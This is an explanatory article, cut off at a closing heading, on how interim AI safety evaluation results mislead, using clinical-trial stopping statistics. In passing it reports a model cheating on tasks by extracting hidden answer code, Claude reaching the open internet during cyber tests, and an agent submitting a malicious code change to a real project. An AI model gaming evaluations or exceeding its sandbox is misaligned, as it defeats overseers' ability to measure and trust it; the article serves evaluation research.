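# Reporting AI safety evaluation results before the tests are finished

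## What an incomplete safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests whether the model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it, under conditions the tester sets. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments and outside researchers use them to check those decisions. Many results become public before the testing is finished. The test may still be running, someone may have cut it short, or the developer may have since replaced the version of the model that was tested. These early results can be accurate and useful, but they can also mislead in ways that finished results do not. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago in clinical trials, where stopping at the wrong time can harm patients, and they developed statistical rules and independent committees to deal with it. How well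 those tools suit AI models is less settled.

### From tasks to a score

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or responding to a user who wants help with a crime. An attempt is one execution of the model on one task. A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually repeat each task several times and average the outcomes. The full set of planned attempts is the test run. In *Optimal stopping*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the size of an evaluation as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of repetitions. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used a design of 200 tasks with 10 repetitions each, for 2,000 attempts. The research organisation METR makes six attempts at each of its software tasks, about 1,000 in total, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier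 AI Models*.

A computer program, a person or a second AI model then grades each attempt as a success or a failure, and that decision can matter more than the number of attempts. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

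The grades then go into a score, which is often a plain percentage, but some scoring rules are harsher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The model earns credit only if it withholds unsafe help in every attack in a series. A model that resists each attack 99% of the time would resist all of 100 independent attacks only about 37% of the time, so the same behaviour can look excellent or poor depending on the scoring rule.

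Finally, someone compares the score with a limit. Leading companies set out their limits in published safety frameworks, which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI, for example, defines its threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which GPT-6 Astra reached, in words, as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Applying such a limit takes judgement, because a count of attempts isn't enough to show whether a model has reached it.

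### Five ways to be incomplete

An interim result is any result computed before the planned test run and its analysis are complete. The missing parts vary considerably.

The simplest case is a test that still has attempts left to run, for example when a tester calculates a percentage after 60 of 200 attempts. METR (2026) drew on "preliminary" results from several unreleased evaluations in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Those results may be an example, but "preliminary" could equally mean that the analysis was unfinished.

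Entire evaluations may still be missing when others are finished. When Anthropic published its findings on four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, it had only planned its assessment of a further incident, at AISI. Each finished evaluation may be sound, but the overall account of the model is still incomplete.

A safety evaluation can be incomplete even after the model has finished every attempt, if the grading or checking is not done. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, on 22 September because the earlier scores came from a misconfigured evaluation.

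A result can also be finished in every other respect but concern a model version that is not final. In May 2026, a month after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint solved a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved the attack before, so a reader who relied on the earlier version's results would have underestimated the model.

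Finally, an evaluation is incomplete if the tester abandons a run midway. On 28 July 2026, AISI stopped a group of related evaluations after an agent (a model that acts through software tools) submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project.

These cases need different remedies. When attempts are still to come, the ones already made can serve as a sample of the rest, and statistical methods can account for the missing ones. This requires the tasks to run in random order, which AISI treats as the main practical requirement for stopping early. If the easy tasks run first, the early score reflects the easy tasks. Evaluators can't make a similar inference from one version of a model to the next, or from a finished evaluation to one that nobody has run. An abandoned test run poses a different problem, because the evaluators may have abandoned it over something the model did,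 as AISI did in July.

### Why tests stop short in 2026

METR reports that its evaluation process typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 task attempts could in theory be run in about a day. Infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and attempts have to start again. Software and staff then search the records for cheating, and METR calculates a score only after several reviewers have examined whatever the search flagged. METR also has to set up access to each new model and learn how it behaves.

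The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers often have less time. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. The evaluation group Apollo Research had roughly three days to test GPT-6 Astra, according to the software vendor MindStudio, a second-hand source. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI any access beforehand, according to a Financial Times report that TNW relays in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests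 for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

To widen access, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that researchers complained the scheme fell far short of what the company had promised.

Testing windows are short because of release schedules. A longer evaluation can delay a launch, and it occupies staff whom the developer needs elsewhere. A longer window leaves fewer attempts outstanding, but it also makes it more likely that the version under test is not the final one, because developers keep changing a model until they release it. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days the tested version may drift too far from the one that customers eventually get.

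Cost adds to the pressure, because an agent may work through hundreds of steps on a single task, and every step uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to AISI, some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens. Capping the tokens used on each attempt would save money, but AISI has found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. The obvious way to save money is therefore to run fewer attempts, and AISI has released a software tool that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough.

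### Two errors and a running example

A score from a limited number of attempts is an estimate. Behind it lies a true rate, the share of attempts in which the model would misbehave if the tester could go on making attempts for ever. Nobody observes the true rate, so a verdict can go wrong in two directions. False reassurance means concluding that a model meets a safety limit when it does not. A false alarm means concluding that a model breaches the limit when it does not. (Where the test concerns dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues use the terms "false negative" and "false positive" for these.)

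False reassurance mainly harms the public, who are exposed to a dangerous model that its developer believes is safe, while a false alarm mainly harms the developer, who delays or restricts a product unnecessarily. Either error can harm both groups, since an accident can ruin a company and people lose something when a useful model stays off the market. But the developer often runs the test and announces the result, and the false alarm, which hurts the developer most, is less dangerous than false reassurance.

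An error rate is the probability that a testing procedure leads to a given kind of mistake. Suppose a developer must show that an agent takes a forbidden action, such as deleting the log of its own activity, in fewer than 5% of attempts. The developer plans 200 attempts and counts an attempt as a failure if the agent takes the action. Since the burden of proof lies with the developer, the hypothesis to reject is that the agent's true failure rate is 5% or more. The developer looks at the results once, after the last attempt, and the agent passes if it has 4 failures or fewer.

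At a true rate of exactly 5%, an agent will average 10 failures in 200 attempts, but luck can bring the number down to 4. To find out how often, one adds up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures:

P(4 or fewer failures) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k), for k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.026

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 attempts fail. The chance of false reassurance is therefore 2.6%. Higher true failure rates make false reassurance less likely, so 2.6% is the highest chance possible under the hypothesis. Researchers often accept an error rate of up to 5%, a convention unrelated to the 5% safety limit. A cut-off of 4 failures is the most lenient that meets this convention, because a cut-off of 5 would raise the chance of false reassurance to 6.2%.

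The same formula gives the chance of a pass at other true rates.

| True rate of the forbidden action | Chance of passing (4 or fewer failures in 200) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 4% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 8% | 0.03% |

The upper rows show the risk to the developer. An agent with a true rate of 2% is well within the limit but still misses the pass mark in 37% of test runs. At 4%, it misses in about nine out of ten. Missing the mark shows only that the developer has not proved the agent safe enough, so reporting a miss as a breach is a false alarm when the true rate is 2%. A test with 200 attempts can hardly distinguish 4% from 5%, so a developer who suspects that the agent is near the limit has good reason to want more attempts, or to stop when the results happen to look favorable.

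Two further terms describe the strength of a particular result. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the hypothesis were true, calculated here at its borderline of 5%. Four failures give a p-value of 0.026, and five give 0.062. The p-value is not the probability that the agent is unsafe, although readers often take it for that. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a procedure that, over many test runs, captures the true rate at least a stated share of the time. After 4 failures in 200, the observed rate is 2% and the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.5%, entirely below the limit. After 5 failures, it runs from about 1.0% to 5.2%, so it no longer excludes a rate of 5%.

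All of this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure. That assumption is less reliable when attempts repeat the same task. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts at a task that always ends the same way provide little more information than one. The example fits the assumption best if the developer uses 200 different tasks and makes one attempt at each.

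The 2.6% figure also assumes that the developer checks the count only once. If the developer checks it several times during testing and can declare a pass at any favourable check, the risk of false reassurance is higher than the formula gives.

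## Optional stopping and peeking

Peeking and optional stopping together push the risk of false reassurance above 2.6%. Peeking means looking at accumulating results with a method that assumes a single look at the end. Optional stopping means letting the results so far decide when data collection ends, so a run ended by a power cut doesn't count. The risk rises when someone applies a single-look test repeatedly and stops once the result is favorable. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A developer who calculates an ordinary p-value after 100 attempts, and then runs the other 100 whatever it shows, has peeked without optional stopping. A tester who uses a method designed for several looks can let the results decide when to stop without peeking.

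*Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) describes how optional stopping happens in practice. Researchers run a first round of experiments, find that the result is not quite significant, and add a few more experiments at a time until they reach a p-value of 0.05 or give up. Clinical researchers once worked in much the same way. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials. They had analysed results during 33 of the trials, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

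### Two looks instead of one

Suppose the developer in the running example also checks the results after 100 attempts and applies the same 5% convention there. The most lenient cut-off the convention allows is then 1 failure. If the agent has 0 or 1 failures, the developer stops and announces a pass. Otherwise the developer continues to 200 attempts, and the agent passes with at most 4 failures, as before.

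At a true rate of 5%, the chance of at most 1 failure in 100 attempts is 3.7%. The chance of at most 4 in 200, taken alone, is 2.6%. Both are below 5%, but the agent now has two opportunities to pass. It can pass at the first look, or it can miss there and still finish with 4 failures or fewer. The second route requires 2, 3 or 4 failures in the first hundred attempts and a lucky second hundred:

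- 2 failures, then at most 2 more: 0.0812 × 0.1183 = 0.00960
- 3 failures, then at most 1 more: 0.1396 × 0.0371 = 0.00518
- 4 failures, then none: 0.1781 × 0.0059 = 0.00105

These add up to 0.0158, so the combined chance is

P(false reassurance) = 0.0371 + 0.0158 = 0.0529, or 5.3%.

Simply adding 3.7% and 2.6% would give 6.3%, which counts twice the 1.1% of test runs that would have passed at both looks.

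One extra look has doubled the risk, and more looks raise it further. If the developer checks after every attempt, the agent can first pass at attempt 59 with no failures, because with fewer attempts even a perfect record is too likely to be luck. After that, it passes if it has at most 1 failure by attempt 93, 2 by attempt 124, 3 by attempt 153 or 4 by attempt 181. The same kind of sum gives the chance of a pass at some point in the 200 attempts.

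| True rate of the forbidden action | One look, at 200 | Looks at 100 and 200 | A look after every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| 8% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.1% |

Frequent looks make a safe agent more likely to pass, but they raise an unsafe agent's chance by a much larger multiple, and the largest is in the bottom row. An agent that misbehaves in 8% of attempts almost never gets through 200 attempts with only 4 failures, but it is considerably more likely to have a run of 59 with none.

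Extending a finished test run has the same effect. Suppose the agent has 5 failures after 200 attempts, one too many to pass, and the developer decides to run eight more. If the agent gets through all eight without a failure, the total is 5 failures in 208, which would pass an ordinary 5% test planned for 208 attempts. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% will do this about two times in three. A developer who always extends the run in this situation raises the risk of false reassurance from 2.6% to 5.0%.

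### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how often a researcher who tests at the 5% level at every look will reject a true hypothesis at least once. Pocock gives the figures for a trial of two equally good treatments, with equally spaced looks and a normally distributed measurement.

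| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. The rate for ten looks is 19% because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting clinical trials, puts the rate for five interim analyses "closer to 19%", but the table lists that figure for ten looks.

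Repeated testing inflates the error rate more slowly at first when outcomes are pass-or-fail. Ludbrook quotes figures from Armitage and his colleagues for testing after every observation. The error rate is 5.5% after 10 pass-or-fail observations and 22.7% after 100, compared with 19.4% and 37.4% for normally distributed measurements. The first few looks are harmless because there are too few observations to reach significance, which is also why the agent could not pass before attempt 59. Someone testing whether a coin is fair cannot reject fairness after five tosses, since even five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post by Statistics in Seattle, simulated the pass-or-fail case with 10,000 sequences for each entry and also found an error rate of 22.7% after 100 observations, rising to 26% after 150.

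If the looks never end, a false rejection is certain. For example, a developer might test an agent with a true rate of exactly 5% and look after 100 attempts, then after 10,000, then after a million, and so on. Only 1% of the data at each new look comes from the previous one, so each look is almost a fresh test with about a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of avoiding a false pass at all k looks is therefore roughly 0.95^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

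The exact result is the law of the iterated logarithm. Let S be the number of failures in n attempts. The standardised score,

Z = (S − 0.05n) / √(n × 0.05 × 0.95),

measures how far the count has strayed from its expected value, in units of its typical variation. An ordinary test compares Z with a fixed threshold, such as −1.645 for a pass at the 5% level. But as n grows, chance alone keeps carrying Z out to about √(2 ln ln n) on either side of zero. That quantity is about 2.0 at a thousand attempts and 2.5 at a billion, and it has no upper limit. Z must therefore cross any fixed threshold eventually. The growth is extremely slow, which is why a thousand looks bring the error only to 53%.

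A false pass is eventually certain only if the true rate is exactly at the threshold. If the true rate is 8%, the observed rate settles near 8% as attempts accumulate, and a false pass becomes less and less likely. Most of the risk of falsely passing such an agent therefore comes from the early looks.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) that these inflated figures are the probability that the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, rejects a true hypothesis at or before a given look. Many Bayesian statisticians accept the arithmetic but deny that it bears on the evidence in a particular set of data, and Pilditch works in the Bayesian tradition. Those who want to keep the error rate at 5% can require stronger evidence at each look. McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten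 looks would achieve this, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

### Good news and bad news

The kind of result that ends a test run determines which error becomes more likely. The developer above stops early only when the results are good, so false reassurance becomes more likely. If people treat a missed pass mark as a breach, false alarms become slightly less likely, because an agent with a true rate of 2% misses the mark in 33% of test runs instead of 37%.

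Now suppose that a critic of the developer runs the test to prove a breach. The critic must reject the hypothesis that the agent's true failure rate is below 5%. At the 5% significance level, this takes at least 10 failures in 100 attempts or at least 16 in 200. An agent just inside the limit has a 2.8% chance of reaching the first threshold and a 4.4% chance of reaching the second. If the critic looks after 100 attempts, stops if there are at least 10 failures and otherwise continues to 200, the chance of a false alarm is 5.9%. A tester who would stop early for either surprisingly many or surprisingly few failures raises the risk of both a false alarm and a false pass.

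### Why a striking early result overshoots

Optional stopping also distorts the estimated failure rate. Under the two-look rule, the developer stops at 100 attempts only if there are 0 or 1 failures, so every test run that stops early has an observed rate of 0% or 1%, whatever the true rate. For an agent with a true rate of 2%, about 40% of test runs stop early, and their average observed rate is 0.67%, a third of the true rate. The verdict that this agent is within the limit is correct, but anyone who uses the observed rate from these runs to predict how often it will misbehave in service will greatly underestimate the risk.

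Stopping on bad news has the opposite effect and overstates the failure rate. A tester who runs the same agent until its first failure, then divides one by the number of attempts, will report a rate of 8% on average. This is four times the true rate, because a failure in the first few attempts produces a very high estimate.

Medical researchers stopped a trial of the drug bisoprolol in patients having vascular surgery after recruiting 112 of a planned 266 patients, according to HealthDay's *Too many drug trials stopped early*. They announced a 91% reduction in deaths and heart attacks, but longer studies later showed the result was a fluke. By contrast, the monitoring committee for a group of three trials called CHARM let them continue past what Applied Clinical Trials calls a "random high". The difference in mortality had shrunk to 9% by the end.

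### The dispute over trials stopped early

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measures the overshoot across medicine. It collects 91 trials that investigators stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and compares them with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that were not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

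The comparison used relative risk, the rate of an event such as death in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower number means a greater benefit. On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk in the other trials were 0.8, a 20% reduction, it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when combined.

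The overshoot depended heavily on how many events, such as deaths or heart attacks, the stopped trial had recorded. The ratio was 0.37 in trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in larger ones. After accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues detected no effect of a formal stopping rule. Such a rule limits how often a trial reaches a false conclusion, but it does not make the estimate accurate when the trial stops.

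Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial joins the stopped group because its observed effect is large, so the stopped trials were bound to look better than the rest. They likened the analysis to moving patients who had done well into the treatment group after the fact. In the same exchange of letters, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure and that nobody can judge it from a subset of the procedure's results. They argued that leaving the stopped trials out of a combined estimate would itself create a substantial bias. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, supported this with theory and simulations. The combined estimate understated the benefit when they excluded the stopped trials and was unbiased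 when they included every trial.

For the agent in the running example with a true failure rate of 2%, test runs that stop at 100 attempts average 0.67%, and those that continue to 200 average 2.45%. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and divided all the failures by all the attempts, the result would converge to exactly 2%, because the low rates in the short runs offset the high rates in the long ones. Discarding the short runs as unreliable would leave an average of 2.45%, which is too high.

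Bassler's group replied that the overshoot was smaller, with a ratio of 0.85, but still present when they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. They also doubted that real trials behave like simulated ones, because journals favour positive results, investigators apply stopping rules loosely, and an apparent success can discourage others from running the trials that would correct it.

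*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) gives a plausible example of the last problem. Four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest, taken together, suggested a 17% reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.05. For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling, and nobody ran another trial comparing it with no temperature control. A fifth trial then compared target temperatures of 33°C and 36°C, and when researchers added its results, the apparent benefit was no longer significant. Although no single trial had stopped early, the field as a whole had stopped when the combined result was favourable.

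The two sides now disagree less. Bassler and several of his co-authors were among those who derived the biases mathematically in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* (Walter, Guyatt and colleagues, 2019). Averaged over all trials with a stopping rule, the bias is usually less than 10% of the true benefit. But trials that do stop early can be quite misleading, especially if stopping early was unlikely. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials, half of them of drugs with no effect. In typical trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed one. Selecting striking results inflates them even without early stopping. When the same trials ran to completion, those that reached significance still overstated the reduction by about 5 percentage points,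 compared with 15 for those that stopped early.

Both sides are therefore right, but about different questions. If a reader has every test run of a model, the runs that stopped early belong in the total and distort it little. But the reader of a safety announcement usually has one test run, and if it stopped because the results looked good, the reported failure rate is probably too low. The decision to stop can still be right. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney cite a trial of combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer that stopped after 90 patients. After three years, 30% of those who received both treatments were alive, against none of those who received radiotherapy alone, and the survival gap was nearly as wide after five. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agree that estimates of benefit from trials stopped early run high, but they recommend correcting the estimate by known statistical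 methods instead of keeping patients on a clearly worse treatment to obtain a more precise one.

### Hard cases

Optional stopping means choosing when to stop collecting data based on the results so far, so that different results would have changed when collection ended.

Stopping when the budget runs out is usually acceptable, because the results don't affect the stopping point. If the money for the running example ends after 130 attempts, the developer can analyse them as though 130 had been the planned number. The cut-off becomes 2 failures, and an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would have 2 or fewer 3.9% of the time. This analysis is no longer valid if a manager looks at the results before deciding whether to pay for more attempts. It is also invalid, less obviously, if the budget is in tokens and the agent uses more of them when it misbehaves. Test runs with many failures then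 end after fewer attempts, so the results affect the stopping point even if nobody has looked at them.

The same reasoning applies to outside testers whose access expires. An end date that the developer fixes in advance does not raise the error rate, although a short window allows fewer attempts and so gives a less precise estimate. But if the developer can see the results as they accumulate and extends access only when those results are disappointing, that is optional stopping, even if the testers never look at the interim results.

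AISI's decision in July 2026 to halt evaluations over an agent's malicious code change fits the definition of optional stopping, since the agent's behaviour was the reason for stopping. The decision was plainly sensible, but a failure rate calculated in the usual way from the interrupted attempts would tend to be too high, as it would for a tester who stops at the first failure.

The most difficult case is an engineer who checks a dashboard after 100 attempts, sees 3 failures and continues. The test run finishes with 4 failures in 200, and the agent passes. If the engineer would have continued whatever the dashboard showed, the risk of false reassurance is still 2.6%. If the engineer would have announced the result early after seeing 0 or 1 failures, the risk is 5.3%, even though the test run went to its planned end and the data are identical. The risks differ only because of what the engineer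 would have done, which outsiders cannot check unless someone wrote down the stopping rule before the first attempt.

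## Planned looks, stopping boundaries and spending functions

If a developer writes down a stopping rule before the first attempt, outsiders can check it and the developer can calculate the total risk of error in advance. Medical statisticians use this kind of calculation to look at a trial several times while holding its error rate to 5%. In a group sequential design, the investigators fix the looks beforehand and set a stopping boundary, the strength of evidence required at each look before the trial may end. The total error is the chance of a false rejection at the first look, plus the chance of not rejecting at the first look but falsely rejecting at the second, and so on. To keep this total at 5%, the investigators must require stronger evidence at each look than an ordinary 5% test does.

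Many boundaries bring the sum to 5%. They differ in how they divide the permitted error between the early looks and the end.

### Three boundaries for five looks

Pocock proposed in 1977 that investigators use the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a boundary that starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. Under this boundary, according to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), the standardised score Z at look j of K must exceed c√(K/j). For five looks c is about 2.04, so the required score falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. The Haybittle–Peto boundary, named after John Haybittle and Richard Peto, requires a p-value of 0.001 at every interim look and leaves the final test at the usual 0.05.

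The table gives the p-value needed to stop at each of five equally spaced looks. The p-values are two-sided, so they count surprising results in either direction.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.0158 | 0.0413 | 0.05 |

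Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but the final test stricter. A final p-value of 0.03 would be significant in a trial with a single look, but not under this boundary. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes a very early stop almost impossible and leaves the final test close to an ordinary one. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) describes this type as the most common choice for trials with one main outcome, because an early stop then requires a large observed effect to make up for the small amount of data. Haybittle–Peto is the easiest to explain. Its total error can slightly exceed 5%, but it cannot exceed 4 × 0.1% + 5% = 5.4%.

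The choice of boundary can decide whether a trial stops. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke. Its investigators planned looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data and chose a fairly lenient boundary, a one-sided p-value of 0.0125 at the first look. They stopped at that look, after 174 of 690 planned patients, with a p-value of 0.004. Under either of the stricter boundaries the trial would have continued. When the investigators added the 47 patients who had joined in the meantime, the estimated benefit barely changed (the odds ratio went from 2.24 to 2.28). This is weak confirmation, because most of the patients in the second analysis were also in the first.

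A developer who wants to show that an agent is safe can usually accept a strict early boundary, because continuing only means running more attempts. A tester watching for a breach in a model that people already use has more reason to choose Pocock's boundary.

### Stopping for futility

Investigators may also end a trial because it is unlikely to reach its goal, which they call stopping for futility. In the running example, the clearest case is the fifth failure, because the agent can no longer finish with 4 or fewer and further attempts cannot change the verdict. If the developer stops at that point, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% needs 99 attempts on average instead of 200, and an agent with a rate of 8% needs about 62. The risk of false reassurance stays at 2.6%, because stopping then never passes an agent that would have failed the full test.

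Most futility rules act sooner, while success is still possible. Many use conditional power, the chance of success at the end given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ciolino and colleagues list three common assumptions: the effect the investigators originally hoped for, the effect observed so far, and no effect. Suppose the agent has failed 3 of its first 100 attempts and can fail only one more and still pass. If its true failure rate is 2%, as the developer hoped, it has a 40% chance of passing. If the rate is the 3% observed so far, the chance is 19%, and at the 5% limit it is 3.7%. Investigators typically stop when conditional power is below 10% to 20%, so the decision here depends on which assumption they use.

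Giving up early lowers the chance of passing. If the developer always stops when the first 100 attempts include 3 or more failures, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% passes 54% of the time instead of 63%. The risk of false reassurance also falls, from 2.6% to 2.0%. If the developer uses that margin to relax the pass mark, the error limit holds only if everyone follows the futility rule, which statisticians then call binding. Ciolino and colleagues recommend nonbinding rules, which a monitoring committee may overrule in the light of other evidence.

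Their example is SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after stroke. It stopped for futility at the last of four interim looks, after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. Favourable outcomes were about as common with intensive control (20.5%) as with standard care (21.6%). In a safety evaluation, stopping for this reason would mean that the system had missed the pass mark, not that it had breached a limit.

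### Spending the permitted error

The original group sequential designs required investigators to fix the number of looks before the trial and space them equally. Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach* lists both requirements as drawbacks. They are hard to meet because committees meet when their members are available, and data arrive late. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, removed both requirements with the spending function, a prespecified rule for how much of the total permitted error may be used by each point in the trial.

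Let t be the share of the planned information collected so far, from 0 to 1, and let α be the total permitted error. A spending function α\*(t) starts at 0, never decreases and reaches α at t = 1. The investigators then work out the boundary one look at a time, as *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* sets out. Under the hypothesis that the trial is trying to reject, the boundary must satisfy

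P(cross at look 1) = α\*(t₁)

P(cross at look k, having crossed at no earlier look) = α\*(tₖ) − α\*(tₖ₋₁)

These probabilities add up to a total error of α\*(1) = α, because every term except the last cancels. Each equation involves only the present look and earlier ones, so the investigators don't need to know when the next look will come or how many will follow.

The most widely used function follows from the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. That boundary requires Z to exceed c/√t, which is the same as requiring Z√t to exceed a constant c. If the hypothesis is true and the sample is large, Z√t wanders like a Brownian motion, a random path with no drift whose variance at time t is t. Once such a path has reached c, it is equally likely to be above or below c at any later time. The chance that it has reached c by time t is therefore twice the chance that it lies above c at time t, or 2[1 − Φ(c/√t)],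 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to α at t = 1 gives the constant, which is 1.96 when α is 5%. The two standard formulas are:

O'Brien–Fleming type: α\*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)], where z is the normal value exceeded with probability α/2

Pocock type: α\*(t) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

The second formula produces boundaries close to Pocock's. *Sequential monitoring of response-adaptive randomized clinical trials* (2010) places a linear function, αt, between the two. For a total of 5%, the cumulative error spent is as follows.

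| Share of the data | O'Brien–Fleming type | Linear | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 3.75% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With one look halfway and one at the end, the O'Brien–Fleming type function requires a one-sided p-value below 0.0056 at the first look. This leaves 4.4% of false-positive probability for the final look, where the threshold is about 0.048. If the first look is delayed until 60% of the data are in, 1.1% is spent there, and the investigators recalculate the final threshold.

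Published thresholds can look different because many trials test in both directions. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives the two-sided version, which in effect applies the one-sided formula to each side with half the error. The two-sided version explains the thresholds planned for a Helicobacter trial in stomach cancer patients, *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*. The investigators will do one interim analysis, at half of about 66 expected events, and require a p-value of 0.003 then and 0.049 at the end.

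The choice of spending function also affects when a trial stops for futility. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups got worse or died. Under the O'Brien–Fleming type design, the trial would have stopped for futility after two thirds of the events if the ratio was above 0.88. The observed ratio was 0.87, so the trial would have continued. The Pocock type design had a limit of 0.85, and the ratio at its own second look was 0.88, so the trial would have stopped. The Pocock type design also needed 838 patients, compared with 702 for the O'Brien–Fleming type.

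Some statisticians doubt that elaborate spending functions are worth the trouble. *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008) argues that they improve little on a simple Haybittle–Peto rule, because most of the error usually remains for the final look anyway. That argument is strongest when the looks take place as planned.

Even with a spending function, the timing of the looks must not depend on the results, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes. A committee may meet early because of a holiday, but if it schedules an extra look because the last one was promising, the calculation no longer guarantees the 5% limit.

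### Repairing the running example

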